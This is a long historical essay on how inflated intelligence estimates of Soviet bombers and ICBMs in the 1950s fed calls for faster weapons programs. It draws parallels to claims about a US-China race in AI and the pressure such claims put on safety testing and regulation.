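# Overestimates of rival progress as a cause of haste, from the missile gap to AI

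## How a wrong estimate of a rival can lead to haste

Each side in an arms race or a technology race has to judge the other's progress, usually from scraps of evidence such as an aerial photograph of a factory, a radar trace of a test flight, or a boast in a speech. An overestimate is a judgment that a rival has, or will soon have, more capability than it does. The best-known cases come from the 1950s, when American intelligence agencies credited the Soviet Union with far more long-range bombers than it had, and then with far more missiles. Advocates of faster American weapons programs cited those estimates in arguing for them. People have since made a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI), with China as the rival, and the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 strengthened it.

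The missiles in question in the 1950s were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Their number mattered because of the fear of a first strike, a surprise attack that destroys the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A government that expects its rival to be able to launch a first strike within two or three years will not feel it has time to wait for better evidence. But the evidence it already had could be very poor. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject, puts the actual number at four.

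### From belief to danger

A government or company wrongly believes that its rival is close behind or already ahead, so it decides to go faster. Going faster reduces its safety margin, which is the time, testing and precaution between having a working technology and using it. A smaller margin makes accidents and panicky decisions more likely.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. A government may have wanted the new weapon anyway and welcomed the estimate as a justification. It may speed up the work by paying for two projects at once, and still test as carefully as before. And if the rival really is about to attack, deploying a weapon with a few faults may be safer than waiting until they are fixed.

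A belief about a rival's progress pushes more strongly towards haste when falling behind would be more dangerous. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that a state which a surprise attack cannot destroy has "a margin of time and error", so it can watch an ambiguous threat for a while without matching every weapon. His example is the American dispute over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides could have disagreed about the need to hurry even if they had agreed on every fact about Soviet physics. Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while supporters thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

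In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a similar process for AI. They warn that a country racing to build AI far more capable than people could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of what it has built. Bombers and missiles posed no real equivalent of the last risk, which makes the safety margin more important, since a country that wins the race by skimping on safety might suffer along with everybody else. Legislators can also shrink that margin by deciding not to require safety tests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians use the race with China to argue against regulation at home. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the subject in 2025, he argued that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, and warned against burdening developers with "European-style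 regulations".

### Four questions for every case

Because the steps can come apart, each historical case needs the same four questions:

1. Was the estimate wrong?
2. Did it change the pace?
3. Did the faster pace reduce safety?
4. Could anyone have made a better estimate at the time?

Now that the Cold War archives are open, it is often easy to tell whether an estimate from that period was wrong. It still takes some care, because many estimates gave a range, or an upper limit that newspapers and speeches then presented as a forecast.

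An estimate can also be badly wrong without much effect on policy. Garthoff lists several such errors from the 1950s. The agencies expected too many Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters, and at other times too few ground troops and medium bombers. He judges that none of these errors had an important influence on national policy, while the bomber and long-range missile estimates did.

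Moving more slowly is not safer in itself, because a country can also underestimate the danger from a rival. Jervis gives the example of British policy towards Hitler. Many in Britain had concluded that the First World War grew out of needless mutual suspicion, so they treated Germany's grievances as limited and legitimate, and that policy helped to ruin Europe.

The last question should be answered without hindsight, because analysts at the time did not have the satellites that later found four missiles. A better comparison is with somebody who looked at the same evidence in the same month and came closer to the truth. For the Cold War, a good place to look is the dissents in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is the agreed written judgment of the American intelligence agencies on a question of national security, and the National Intelligence Council, which now produces NIEs,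 describes them as the agencies' most authoritative. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) explains the procedure. Officials first circulate terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, the agencies argue over it, and their heads consider the final text. An agency that still disagrees can put its own view in the text or in a footnote. These dissents matter a great deal for the missile gap, because Garthoff found that Army and Navy intelligence consistently came closer to the truth than the CIA.

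In the 1950s each armed service had the main responsibility for intelligence in its own field, so the American Air Force supplied much of the evidence on Soviet bombers while also asking for bombers of its own. The Congressional Research Service notes that an agency's own outlook can influence its judgment of a threat when that judgment affects the size and shape of American forces.

### Demonstrated, deployed, intended

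The question "How strong is the rival?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is what the rival has demonstrated, for instance in a successful test. The second is what it has deployed, meaning built in numbers and made ready for use. The third is what it intends to build and how it intends to use it.

An estimate can be right about what a rival has demonstrated but wrong about what it has deployed and what it intends. Suppose two countries, Eastland and Westland, are separated by a strait. Westland's sonar follows an Eastland robot submarine across the strait and back, and Westland's analysts report that the machine works. They measure the shipyard from the air and calculate that it has room to have built sixty. They add that Eastland means to blockade the strait, since their own admirals would do that with sixty such machines. The submarine does work, but its hull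 cracks after twenty dives, so the yard has built only three, and Eastland wants a dozen for coastal patrol. Westland's leaders might believe the whole report because part of it is accurate, and rush an untested minefield into the strait.

The analysts' middle step, from room for sixty to sixty, is an inference that intelligence doctrine tried to guard against. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator of the 1950s, separated what a foreign country can do from what it will do. He wrote in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* that judging either takes knowledge, judgment, experience and luck, but that people can learn and refine the work of describing capabilities, whereas predicting what a country will do rests partly on divination. He also distinguished gross capability, which is what a country could do if nobody resisted, from net capability, which is what it could do against the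 opposition it would really meet. Smith complained that the estimates of his day gave no net judgment for the most important case, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, because intelligence officers were not supposed to assess American forces. Readers of such an estimate learned how many divisions the Soviet Union could send west but had to guess how far they would get. An accurate gross figure can therefore alarm people more than the situation warrants.

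Intention is the hardest of the three objects to observe, and the agencies studied it least. Garthoff reports that they devoted virtually all of their collection and analysis to capabilities, and that judgments about intentions were often unstated assumptions.

The same division applies to AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what systems can do and sets no fixed threshold of size, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, which are the numbers the model acquired in training. Compute is the computing capacity available to train AI models, run them and experiment with them. When a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, outsiders can test it themselves, which largely settles what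 it has demonstrated. How many copies the company can run for customers, or how soon it can train a successor, depends on its compute, which outsiders must estimate. Test scores are very little evidence of whether its managers or its government want to build superintelligence.

### Honest error and useful alarm

Some overestimates are honest mistakes under uncertainty. The estimators of the 1950s had little evidence and a reason to err on the high side. As Garthoff describes it, they thought that underestimating the worst threat could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only mean too much insurance. Erring high would have been sensible if excess insurance had been the only consequence. But this reasoning leaves out the consequences that matter most here, which are the tests that a hurried program drops and the rival's response to the program.

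Ordinary psychology also encourages overestimates. Swaine (2022), in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military*, reviews research suggesting that people detect too many threats rather than too few, and that experts easily imagine paths to war but pay less attention to threats that never led to one. People also look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Swaine concedes that this habit could also produce an underestimate, but he thinks an overestimate is more likely in the United States because of what he calls the paranoid style of its domestic politics.

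Other overestimates serve someone's interests. In 1947 President Truman wanted money for Greece and Turkey from a public that was tired of war, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people". Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses this story to distinguish knowing exaggeration from the sincere emphasis of someone who believes the danger is enormous. The two can look identical from outside. Politicians also have an electoral reason to overstate threats, because voters usually punish them more for seeming to underrate a threat than for overrating it. Mitt Romney was an exception in 2012, when he suffered politically for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat.

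Writers define "threat inflation" differently. Rosenberg keeps the term for deliberate exaggeration. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter from the Cato Institute, applies it to any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, such as warning someone on a beginners' ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanches with stories from the Canadian Rockies, even though every word may be true. In this wider sense, threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, whether by honest error or for advantage. The wider sense suits historical work better because historians can compare a claim with the evidence of its day even when no document shows what the speaker privately believed.

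The Cato Institute chapter argues that nations misjudge threats mainly because people deliberately mislead them, and less because of misperception. A weapons program brings large benefits to a few organizations and costs each taxpayer little, so those organizations have good reason to argue for it and hardly anyone has reason to oppose it. They also hold most of the information, since ordinary citizens cannot photograph missile sites. This seems to explain speeches and budget hearings well. It is less convincing for a secret estimate written for officials, where thin evidence and the habit of guarding against the worst can explain most of the error. The cause matters because better intelligence corrects an honest mistake but may do little about an alarm that people find useful. Both Cato and Swaine's Quincy Institute favour a more restrained American foreign policy, which is worth bearing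 in mind when they find threat inflation to be common.

The charge of self-interest already appears in the AI debate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a US–China race for AI dominance began as a fiction, and that many of its promoters gain from it through investment and looser regulation. Such a motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. A company that profits from fear of China may still be right about China. Self-interest can also lead people to understate a threat: the Cato chapter mentions exporters, who may play one down when they would lose a market because of the response.

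Alarm about a rival is hard to calm, whatever caused it. Truman's opponents turned his own language about global communism against him to demand aid for the Chinese Nationalists, and he had to approve it even though he thought it a waste of money. Even a timely correction to an estimate may therefore fail to slow anything down.

### The security dilemma

The rival is also watching the side that estimates its progress, which the discussion so far has left out. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Before 1914, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also cut Germany off from its colonies. The Germans therefore saw a threat in a navy that British leaders considered defensive.

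A simple game shows how a country's decision to speed up can depend on its estimate of a rival. Suppose each of two countries would most like neither to speed up. Its second choice is to speed up alone, its third is for both to speed up, and its last is to hold back alone. Jervis uses this ranking in the Stag Hunt. If the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *p* is the chance that the rival speeds up, then holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Speeding up is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice as long as *p* is below one half. If being left behind would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, holding back is worth 4 − 9*p* and is the better choice only when *p* is below one eighth.

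The numbers are arbitrary, but they show two ways an overestimate can lead a country to rush. It can make the rival seem more likely to race, or it can make falling behind seem so much worse that even a small suspicion that the rival is racing is enough. But if each side would rather race alone than have both hold back, and the game is played once, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side then does better by speeding up, whatever the rival does, so even a perfect estimate of the rival's plans would not slow either one.

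People who overlook the dilemma tend to make it worse. They know that their own weapons are defensive and assume that the rival knows it too, so they read the rival's reaction as proof of aggression. Garthoff found this oversight in the American estimates, which rarely allowed for the possibility that Soviet programs were partly a response to American ones. An overestimate can therefore bring about some of what it predicted. The United States builds missiles to counter Soviet ones that do not exist, the Soviet Union responds by building more of its own, and ten years later the original forecast appears to have been right.

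Better information about a rival can reduce the pressure to rush. Kay Oliver, then the CIA's chief historian, wrote in the introduction to Steury's *Intentions and Capabilities* (1996) that growing confidence in American monitoring of Soviet forces made the arms competition "more restrained and cheaper" than it might have been. That monitoring relied on objects that satellites could photograph. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", and the tests used instead are imprecise and often wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

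## The bomber gap, 1954 to 1957

The Soviet Union let foreigners see very little of its air force, so American analysts studied the parades over Moscow closely. At the May Day parade of 1954 they saw a new four-engine jet bomber, the M-4, which they later called the Bison. It looked like a match for the B-52, which the US Air Force had ordered into full production less than two years before. Both were heavy bombers, meant to attack another continent and return. The Soviet Union also had medium bombers that could just reach North America on a one-way flight.

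A display in 1955 caused much more alarm, though accounts of it differ. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a historical essay printed with declassified estimates, reports that ten Bisons, apparently all that existed, circled the reviewing stand in different formations so that they looked like at least 20. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that ten Bears and Bisons passed the stand six times. The date is also unclear, because the CIA essay places the Bisons at Aviation Day on one page and at May Day on the next.

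The analysts' interpretation of the display is better documented. An air force can never fly all its aircraft on the same day, so 20 in the air implied up to 40 in the inventory. The analysts had not expected mass production until towards the end of the decade, so 40 Bisons this soon after the first sighting implied a crash program. In July 1955 the Soviet Union showed three examples of a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Tu-95 "Bear", which also seemed to be in series production. Once the analysts believed that both bombers were in production, they could project future output.

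### How the forecast grew

The projection appeared in March 1956, in NIE 11-56. The agencies credited the Soviet Union with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears at the start of that year, and expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1959. They thought Soviet factories would build about 700 Bisons to reach that force, or roughly 16 a month. The American goal for the B-52 at about that time was 17 a month, so the agencies were in effect expecting the Soviet Union to build a bomber force like the one the United States was building.

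The agencies wrote that they could not estimate the planned size of the Soviet bomber force with satisfactory confidence, and that their evidence of Bears in operational units was tenuous. Their forecast of 700 bombers rested partly on a judgment about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. The agencies reasoned that Moscow would consider it mandatory to strengthen its ability to destroy American nuclear forces, and would have to rely mainly on bombers until missiles were ready. They also mentioned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead.

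The table shows how the estimates rose and fell. The figures for the last two come from a comparison by John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

| Estimate | Heavy bombers thought to be in service | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | not given | about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 40 Bisons, 35 Bears | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959 |
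| NIE 11-4-56 (1956) | not given | 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957; about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960 |
| CIA memorandum (May 1957) | 35–45 Bisons, 30–40 Bears | none; doubts the figure of 800 |
| NIE 11-4-57 (November 1957) | 90–150, including tankers | 250–450 in 1959; 400–600 in 1960 |
| NIE 11-4-58 (1958) | 100–125, including tankers | 100–150 in 1959; 100–200 in 1960 |

In the end the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, according to the CIA essay, and kept about 100 Bears in service through the Cold War. If the 1958 figures for 1959 were about right, the March 1956 forecast was five to seven times too high. The agencies' 1954 forecast, made before the 1955 displays, was much closer, so the additional evidence had made their estimate worse.

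### Three common claims about the Bison

The bomber gap has become a standard warning in writing about AI. The essay *Are you really in a race?* says that only 30 M-4 bombers existed in 1956, that the Soviet Union built only 93 in total, and that design flaws kept them from reaching the continental United States.

The first number is plausible. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the memorandum listed in the table, gives an estimate of 35 to 45 Bisons in Soviet units in May 1957, so 30 a year earlier would fit. But the agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union had only 40 in January 1956, so their count of existing Bisons was not far off, and most of the error was in the projection. The total of 93 agrees with the CIA essay's "fewer than 100", although some published counts are as high as 125.

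NIE 11-56 said that Soviet bombers attacking North America in 1956 would probably have to stage through forward areas such as the Kola and Chukotski peninsulas. Without those bases, even the Bear could hit only the northernmost American targets unless it flew a one-way mission or refuelled in flight, and Soviet in-flight refuelling was still experimental. The Bison could reach the United States, but it could not fly from its home base to most American cities and back.

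The agencies thought the Soviet Union could already send about 600 bombers against the United States in 1956. By their count it had only 75 heavy bombers, so most of the 600 must have been medium bombers, which is why one-way flights mattered. These figures were also gross capabilities, in Abbot Smith's sense, because they did not subtract the bombers that American defenses would shoot down.

### The pressure for more B-52s

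The Air Force argued for the higher numbers. According to the CIA's 1992 history of the U-2 spy plane, it claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons. Its case reached the public through hearings that a Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, opened on 16 April 1956. General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, testified that the Soviet Union would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s. The Air Force chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, told the senators that he had asked for six more wings of long-range jet bombers, or about 300 B-52s.

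Defense Secretary Charles Wilson disagreed, and Symington called his testimony "inconsistent" with Twining's, according to the press report *Twining Due for New Questioning*. When the Senate debated a $34.9 billion military budget that summer, Democrats planned to add $1.16 billion for the Air Force and Republicans offered $500 million. Most of the extra money would go to B-52s. Wilson replied that he would have asked for the money if he had thought it necessary. LeMay wanted far more, $3.8 billion, according to The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper.

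The subcommittee's majority still concluded that the Soviet Union had more jet heavy bombers than the United States and was building them faster (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*, 1957). As evidence, it cited the 1955 air show, where it said the Soviet Union had flown more of these bombers in one formation than the United States had yet produced. That claim is hard to reconcile with TIME's report soon after the show that Boeing had already built about 30 B-52s. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, a Republican, refused to sign. In *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report* (1957), he called the majority "unduly pessimistic" and wrote that American forces taken together were superior.

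The scare changed the B-52 schedule. After weeks of conflicting reports about Soviet air power in 1955, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott announced that the Air Force would speed up production by 35 percent, to deliver eleven bomber groups, or 500 aircraft, by 1958 instead of 1959. Shortly before the 1956 hearings, Wilson raised the production goal from 17 a month to 20, while Boeing was delivering about six. In 1957 he cut it to 15 and said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production, as TIME's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reported.

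But the United States had already planned most of the build-up to more than 2,500 bombers that *Are you really in a race?* describes as "in response" to the estimates. Most of the bombers were medium B-47s, which entered service in 1953, the year before the Bison appeared. The Air Force had approved full production of the B-52 in August 1952, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This Week in History B-52 Goes Into Production*. Advocates of air power had been asking for more bombers since at least 1948, when a presidential commission wanted 120 more than President Truman did. Symington's own majority attributed the strength of the American bomber force largely to contracts signed many years earlier.

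The bomber gap's traceable effect is therefore smaller than the usual story suggests. Talbott's announcement brought 500 planned aircraft forward by a year, and Wilson's higher goal added three a month on paper. Fear of the Bison may explain some of the later orders among the 744 B-52s Boeing eventually built, but the White House refused the Air Force's request for extra B-52s to "catch up".

There is also little evidence that the faster schedule reduced safety. The B-52 was already in production, and no account of the acceleration mentions skipped tests. But the Symington majority warned of unnecessary deaths from poor maintenance, which it blamed on a shortage of skilled workers. Hundreds more bombers would presumably have made that shortage worse. Wilson pointed out another drawback of hurrying when he slowed production in 1957. An improved B-52 was being tested, and a slower schedule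 would leave the Air Force with fewer of the old model.

### What the U-2 found

The White House could refuse because it had photographs. The U-2 flew above 69,000 feet, out of reach of any Soviet fighter in 1956. Between 20 June and 10 July that year, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. On 5 July, one photographed the Moscow factory that built the Bison.

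The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. According to the CIA's U-2 history, this ended the controversy over Soviet bomber strength. The agencies had predicted 700 heavy bombers in March, four months before the flights, so the forecast could not have come from U-2 photographs. A popular account nevertheless traces the bomber gap to the U-2, claiming that it photographed 30 Bisons at one airfield and that analysts multiplied them by the number of Soviet bases.

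The CIA's version is also oversimplified. The agencies believed Soviet long-range bombers used about 25 home bases, so finding no Bisons at nine bases could not settle how many there were elsewhere. The official forecast also stayed high for more than a year. In May 1957 the CIA's estimators recognised that Soviet production had again fallen behind their figures, but they advised against an immediate correction. They expected better evidence within months and knew the subject was contentious. In November the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), known as NIE 11-4-57, still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960.

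Secrecy probably contributed to the delay. The CIA's security office considered the photographs too sensitive for the agency's publications, and many analysts who worked on the estimates could not see them. Congress knew even less. When the CIA began to give out lower Bison production figures in November 1956 without naming the source, some members suspected that the earlier figures had been used to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had ordered the new ones to hold down spending. Nobody who knew about the U-2 could answer them. The Symington majority still claimed a Soviet lead in its report, which was in print by 1 February 1957, five months after CIA photo interpreters had finished their first evaluation of the July film.

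The flights gave the United States better information about its rival but carried risks. The Soviet government detected the aircraft by radar, mistook them for twin-engine bombers, and protested on 10 July. President Eisenhower stopped the flights that evening. He thought the American reaction to similar Soviet flights would be "drastic", and he worried that Americans would lose confidence in their government if they learned that it had violated international law.

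Some officials came somewhat closer to the truth without new photographs. John Eisenhower noted a three-way split over the November 1957 forecast. The Navy accepted only the bottom of the range, 400 aircraft in 1960 to 1962, and the Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures too high. The Air Force wanted to raise them by having them cover only bombers, with any tankers counted in addition. Even the Navy's number was at least twice the forecast for 1960 that the agencies made a year later.

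### From bombers to missiles

By 1958 the agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union had probably abandoned a rapid build-up of its existing heavy bombers. The obvious explanation was that it had turned to missiles instead. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) lists the curtailed bomber program, "presumably in favor of missiles", among the influences on the people who estimated Soviet ICBMs.

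The agencies were right that Moscow was turning to missiles, a decision it had made by the late 1950s at the latest. But they seem to have kept the premise behind the bomber forecast, that Soviet leaders urgently wanted a large force able to strike the United States. The missing bombers were evidence against that premise. Leaders who had been content with so few Bisons might also be content to wait for a better missile. But in the same 1958 estimate that cut the bomber forecast, the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1962.

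## The missile gap: how the estimates were made and corrected

The figure of 500 was already a year old by then. It came from a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which the American agencies produced in December 1957 in response to two events: the Soviet Union had announced the first successful flight of an ICBM and then, on 4 October, launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies thought the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten prototype missiles in the hands of trained units between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year later, and 500 "two or at most three years" after the first ten. The dates usually quoted for the 500, mid-1960 to mid-1961, assume two years. According to a briefing paper of 11 December, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), the agencies had previously expected the first ten no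 earlier than 1960 or 1961.

The direct evidence was four launches from a new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had carried satellites. The head of intelligence on the Joint Staff thought the other two had been rehearsals for the satellite launches, and that the ICBM test program had therefore not really begun. The agencies knew much more about shorter-range missiles. Soviet crews had fired at least 300 since mid-1953, including 22 in August 1957, and very few seemed to have failed in flight. The agencies could fairly conclude that the Soviet Union was good at rockets, but they had almost no evidence of how many ICBMs it would build.

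The agencies needed a threshold for a "substantial" force and wrote that they had set the number, 500, arbitrarily. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence took its failed forecast of 500 bombers and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The official bomber forecasts do not match 500 as closely as his account suggests, but the missile estimates kept the earlier premise about Soviet aims.

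The agencies had written only that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles, and a statement about what a country could do is hard to prove wrong. But they had also written that Moscow would seek a substantial force as rapidly as possible, and together the two statements amounted to a forecast.

### From 500 down to 25

The first doubts arose from the slow pace of Soviet missile tests. The Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs by August 1958. That November, a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but when it met again in August 1959, there had been 15. The panel concluded that the program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, although it still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962. This account comes from a formerly secret CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in the same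 collection.

In February 1960 the U.S. intelligence agencies began to count Soviet launchers instead of missiles, because a missile without a launcher posed no immediate threat. They based the low end of their estimate on one factory's output and the high end on the output of two. In June 1961 they still could not identify which factory was building the missiles.

The table gives successive estimates of Soviet ICBM strength in mid-1961. The first is in missiles and the others are in launchers. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

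| Estimate | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 possible | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the range |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | accepted the main figure |

The Air Force disagreed more about the future than about the present. In February 1960 it accepted the range for mid-1961 but expected 640 launchers by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 350 to 450. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, thought the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority, not just a force that could deter an attack. By August the disagreements filled 36 footnotes.

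The CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, gives 50 to 100 launchers as the main figure in its ICBM annex, and even the Army and Navy went no lower than "a few". Some accounts credit the estimate with finding that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, but that figure comes from later work. Parkinson and Potter, writing in the early 1970s, give four as the actual number of launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, and explain that it came from analysis of the entire Soviet program in the 1960s. Because four is the number of launchers, the number of missiles may have been somewhat higher.

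By that count, the February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. More surprisingly, the agencies' June 1961 estimate for that same month was still at least twelve times too high.

### The reasoning that failed

Howard Stoertz, who had worked on Soviet matters for the office that drafted the estimates, reviewed them for the CIA in 1968. In his summary, he is frank about the size of the error but maintains that the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis without causing it. According to the review, the United States had good information about Soviet missile testing but almost none about production, and it could not effectively monitor the huge areas where the missiles might be. The estimators relied instead on what they knew of Soviet ability and how much they supposed Moscow valued ICBMs.

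In the State Department's 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies conceded that an exhaustive search had failed to establish a production rate or positively identify any launching site outside the test range. They believed that series production was under way because three years had passed since the first tests and the tests had gone well. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the ICBM threat was too serious for the agencies to leave them out.

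The estimators' most damaging rule was that they could not treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that no missiles had been deployed. The caution was sensible, because missiles could be in places that spy planes had not flown over, but applying it as a standing rule left very little that could lower the estimate.

A failed search is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more likely to succeed. Suppose the available photographs and reports had a one-in-four chance of confirming each launching complex. If the Soviet Union had a single complex, the chance of confirming none would be 75 percent. The June 1961 estimate implied 10 to 15 complexes, and with ten the chance of confirming none would be 0.75^10, or about 6 percent. Finding none should therefore have made the estimators consider a small force much more likely.

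The one-in-four figure is invented, and the sum assumes that the chance of finding each site was independent of the others. If Soviet planners had put every complex where nobody could look, the searchers would have missed them all. That was roughly the position of the Air Force, which attributed the lack of evidence to extreme Soviet secrecy. But this missile was hard to hide because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed fuel that crews could not store in it for long, and had to travel by rail. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, learned from American contractors what a missile base requires. Inlow calculated that 500 operational missiles on the predicted schedule could take up to half a million construction workers. Although the two men could explain why they had not photographed a base, they had no explanation for the lack of any sign of activity on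 that scale.

The estimators also assumed that Moscow would build roughly as many missiles as it could. They made this assumption more precise by asking how many a Soviet planner would need. In February 1960, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* text, they calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would give a very high assurance of severely damaging the bases of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. They thought 1961 would be a tempting year for Moscow because the United States would soon have missiles in protected sites. This was a good analysis of American vulnerability, but it showed what Soviet leaders would want only if they planned to exploit that vulnerability.

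The Soviet Union apparently decided around 1958 to deploy only a small force of its first-generation missile and hurry on with a better one, a decision the US agencies inferred in 1961. The missile worked well for launching satellites but was impractical to keep ready in large numbers. Because it had flown reliably in tests, the estimators had expected many to be deployed. As in the example of the imaginary shipyard in Eastland, the capability was real, but the expected deployment did not follow.

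As late as June 1961, Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence director, thought the estimate gave too little attention to what Moscow could do. He wanted it to include the largest force the evidence allowed, which he put at 200 launchers, and argued that policymakers needed to know what they could not rule out. That is a reasonable request from someone planning a defense, but people can emphasize the highest or lowest number in a range for political reasons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

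### Lower estimates from the same evidence

The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates of the American agencies, and by June 1961 they also had good reasons for them. They argued that building launchers for such a large missile would be a major construction job, which American intelligence would probably have noticed. They added that the Soviet Union normally built a trial launching site at the test range before or alongside operational ones, and that work on such a site for the ICBM had not appeared until 1960. Most of the agencies believed that a site at Polyarnyy Ural in northern Russia had been operational since about January 1960, but construction there had stopped in 1959.

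But officials had reasons to discount these dissenters. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so low estimates of the Soviet missile force served their interests. Kaplan adds that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. An agency that always estimates low will look prescient whenever the threat turns out to be small. The dissenters' argument about construction was a better reason to listen to them, because anyone could have checked it without trusting the Navy.

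Between 1957 and 1961, the British estimated the Soviet ICBM program more accurately than the Americans did, working from very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence. The difference came largely from the assumptions about the Soviet Union that analysts in each country brought to the evidence, with some conservatism in both establishments. This is strong evidence that the Americans could have avoided at least part of their error without better cameras, though better cameras would have helped.

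The British did not have a better method in general, because assumptions that fit one weapons program can fail on another. Their estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the ones that threatened Britain, were poor for most of the period. The Americans did well on medium-range missiles. They put the Soviet force at 250 to 300 launchers in mid-1961, and satellite photographs later supported the figure.

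### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, deliberately encouraged the American overestimate with false claims. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts examined his claims that June and accepted that mass production had begun. They had some reason to believe him, since the first Soviet announcement of an ICBM flight had been true and the agencies had noted in 1957 that Soviet statements of this kind generally rested on real performance.

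Khrushchev seems to have acted out of weakness. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a forum of historians and a former intelligence officer, Tim Naftali described Soviet records. He said that in late 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumers. Khrushchev would cut conventional forces and put the remaining military budget into missiles that would take years to develop. He feared that the United States would exploit the delay, so he hid it. John Prados added that a spy, an American Army officer with access to the national estimates, helped Khrushchev follow what the Americans believed.

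The bluff may have protected the Soviet Union for a while, but it also gave Americans who wanted more missiles their best evidence. Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin and acting as if he had the advantage. As Naftali put it, a president without very good intelligence could hardly tell the public that the Soviets were bluffing and survive politically.

### The gap in American politics

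People in Washington were already worried about a disarming Soviet attack before the December 1957 estimate. That autumn, a government-appointed committee under Rowan Gaither submitted a secret report on the nation's defenses. The Gaither Report warned of a period of maximum danger around the turn of the decade, when Soviet missiles might destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the United States could not retaliate in strength. It focused more on whether American forces could survive a first strike than on the number of missiles each side had. The bombers' vulnerability was real, but judging how soon it would become dangerous required an estimate of the number of Soviet missiles.

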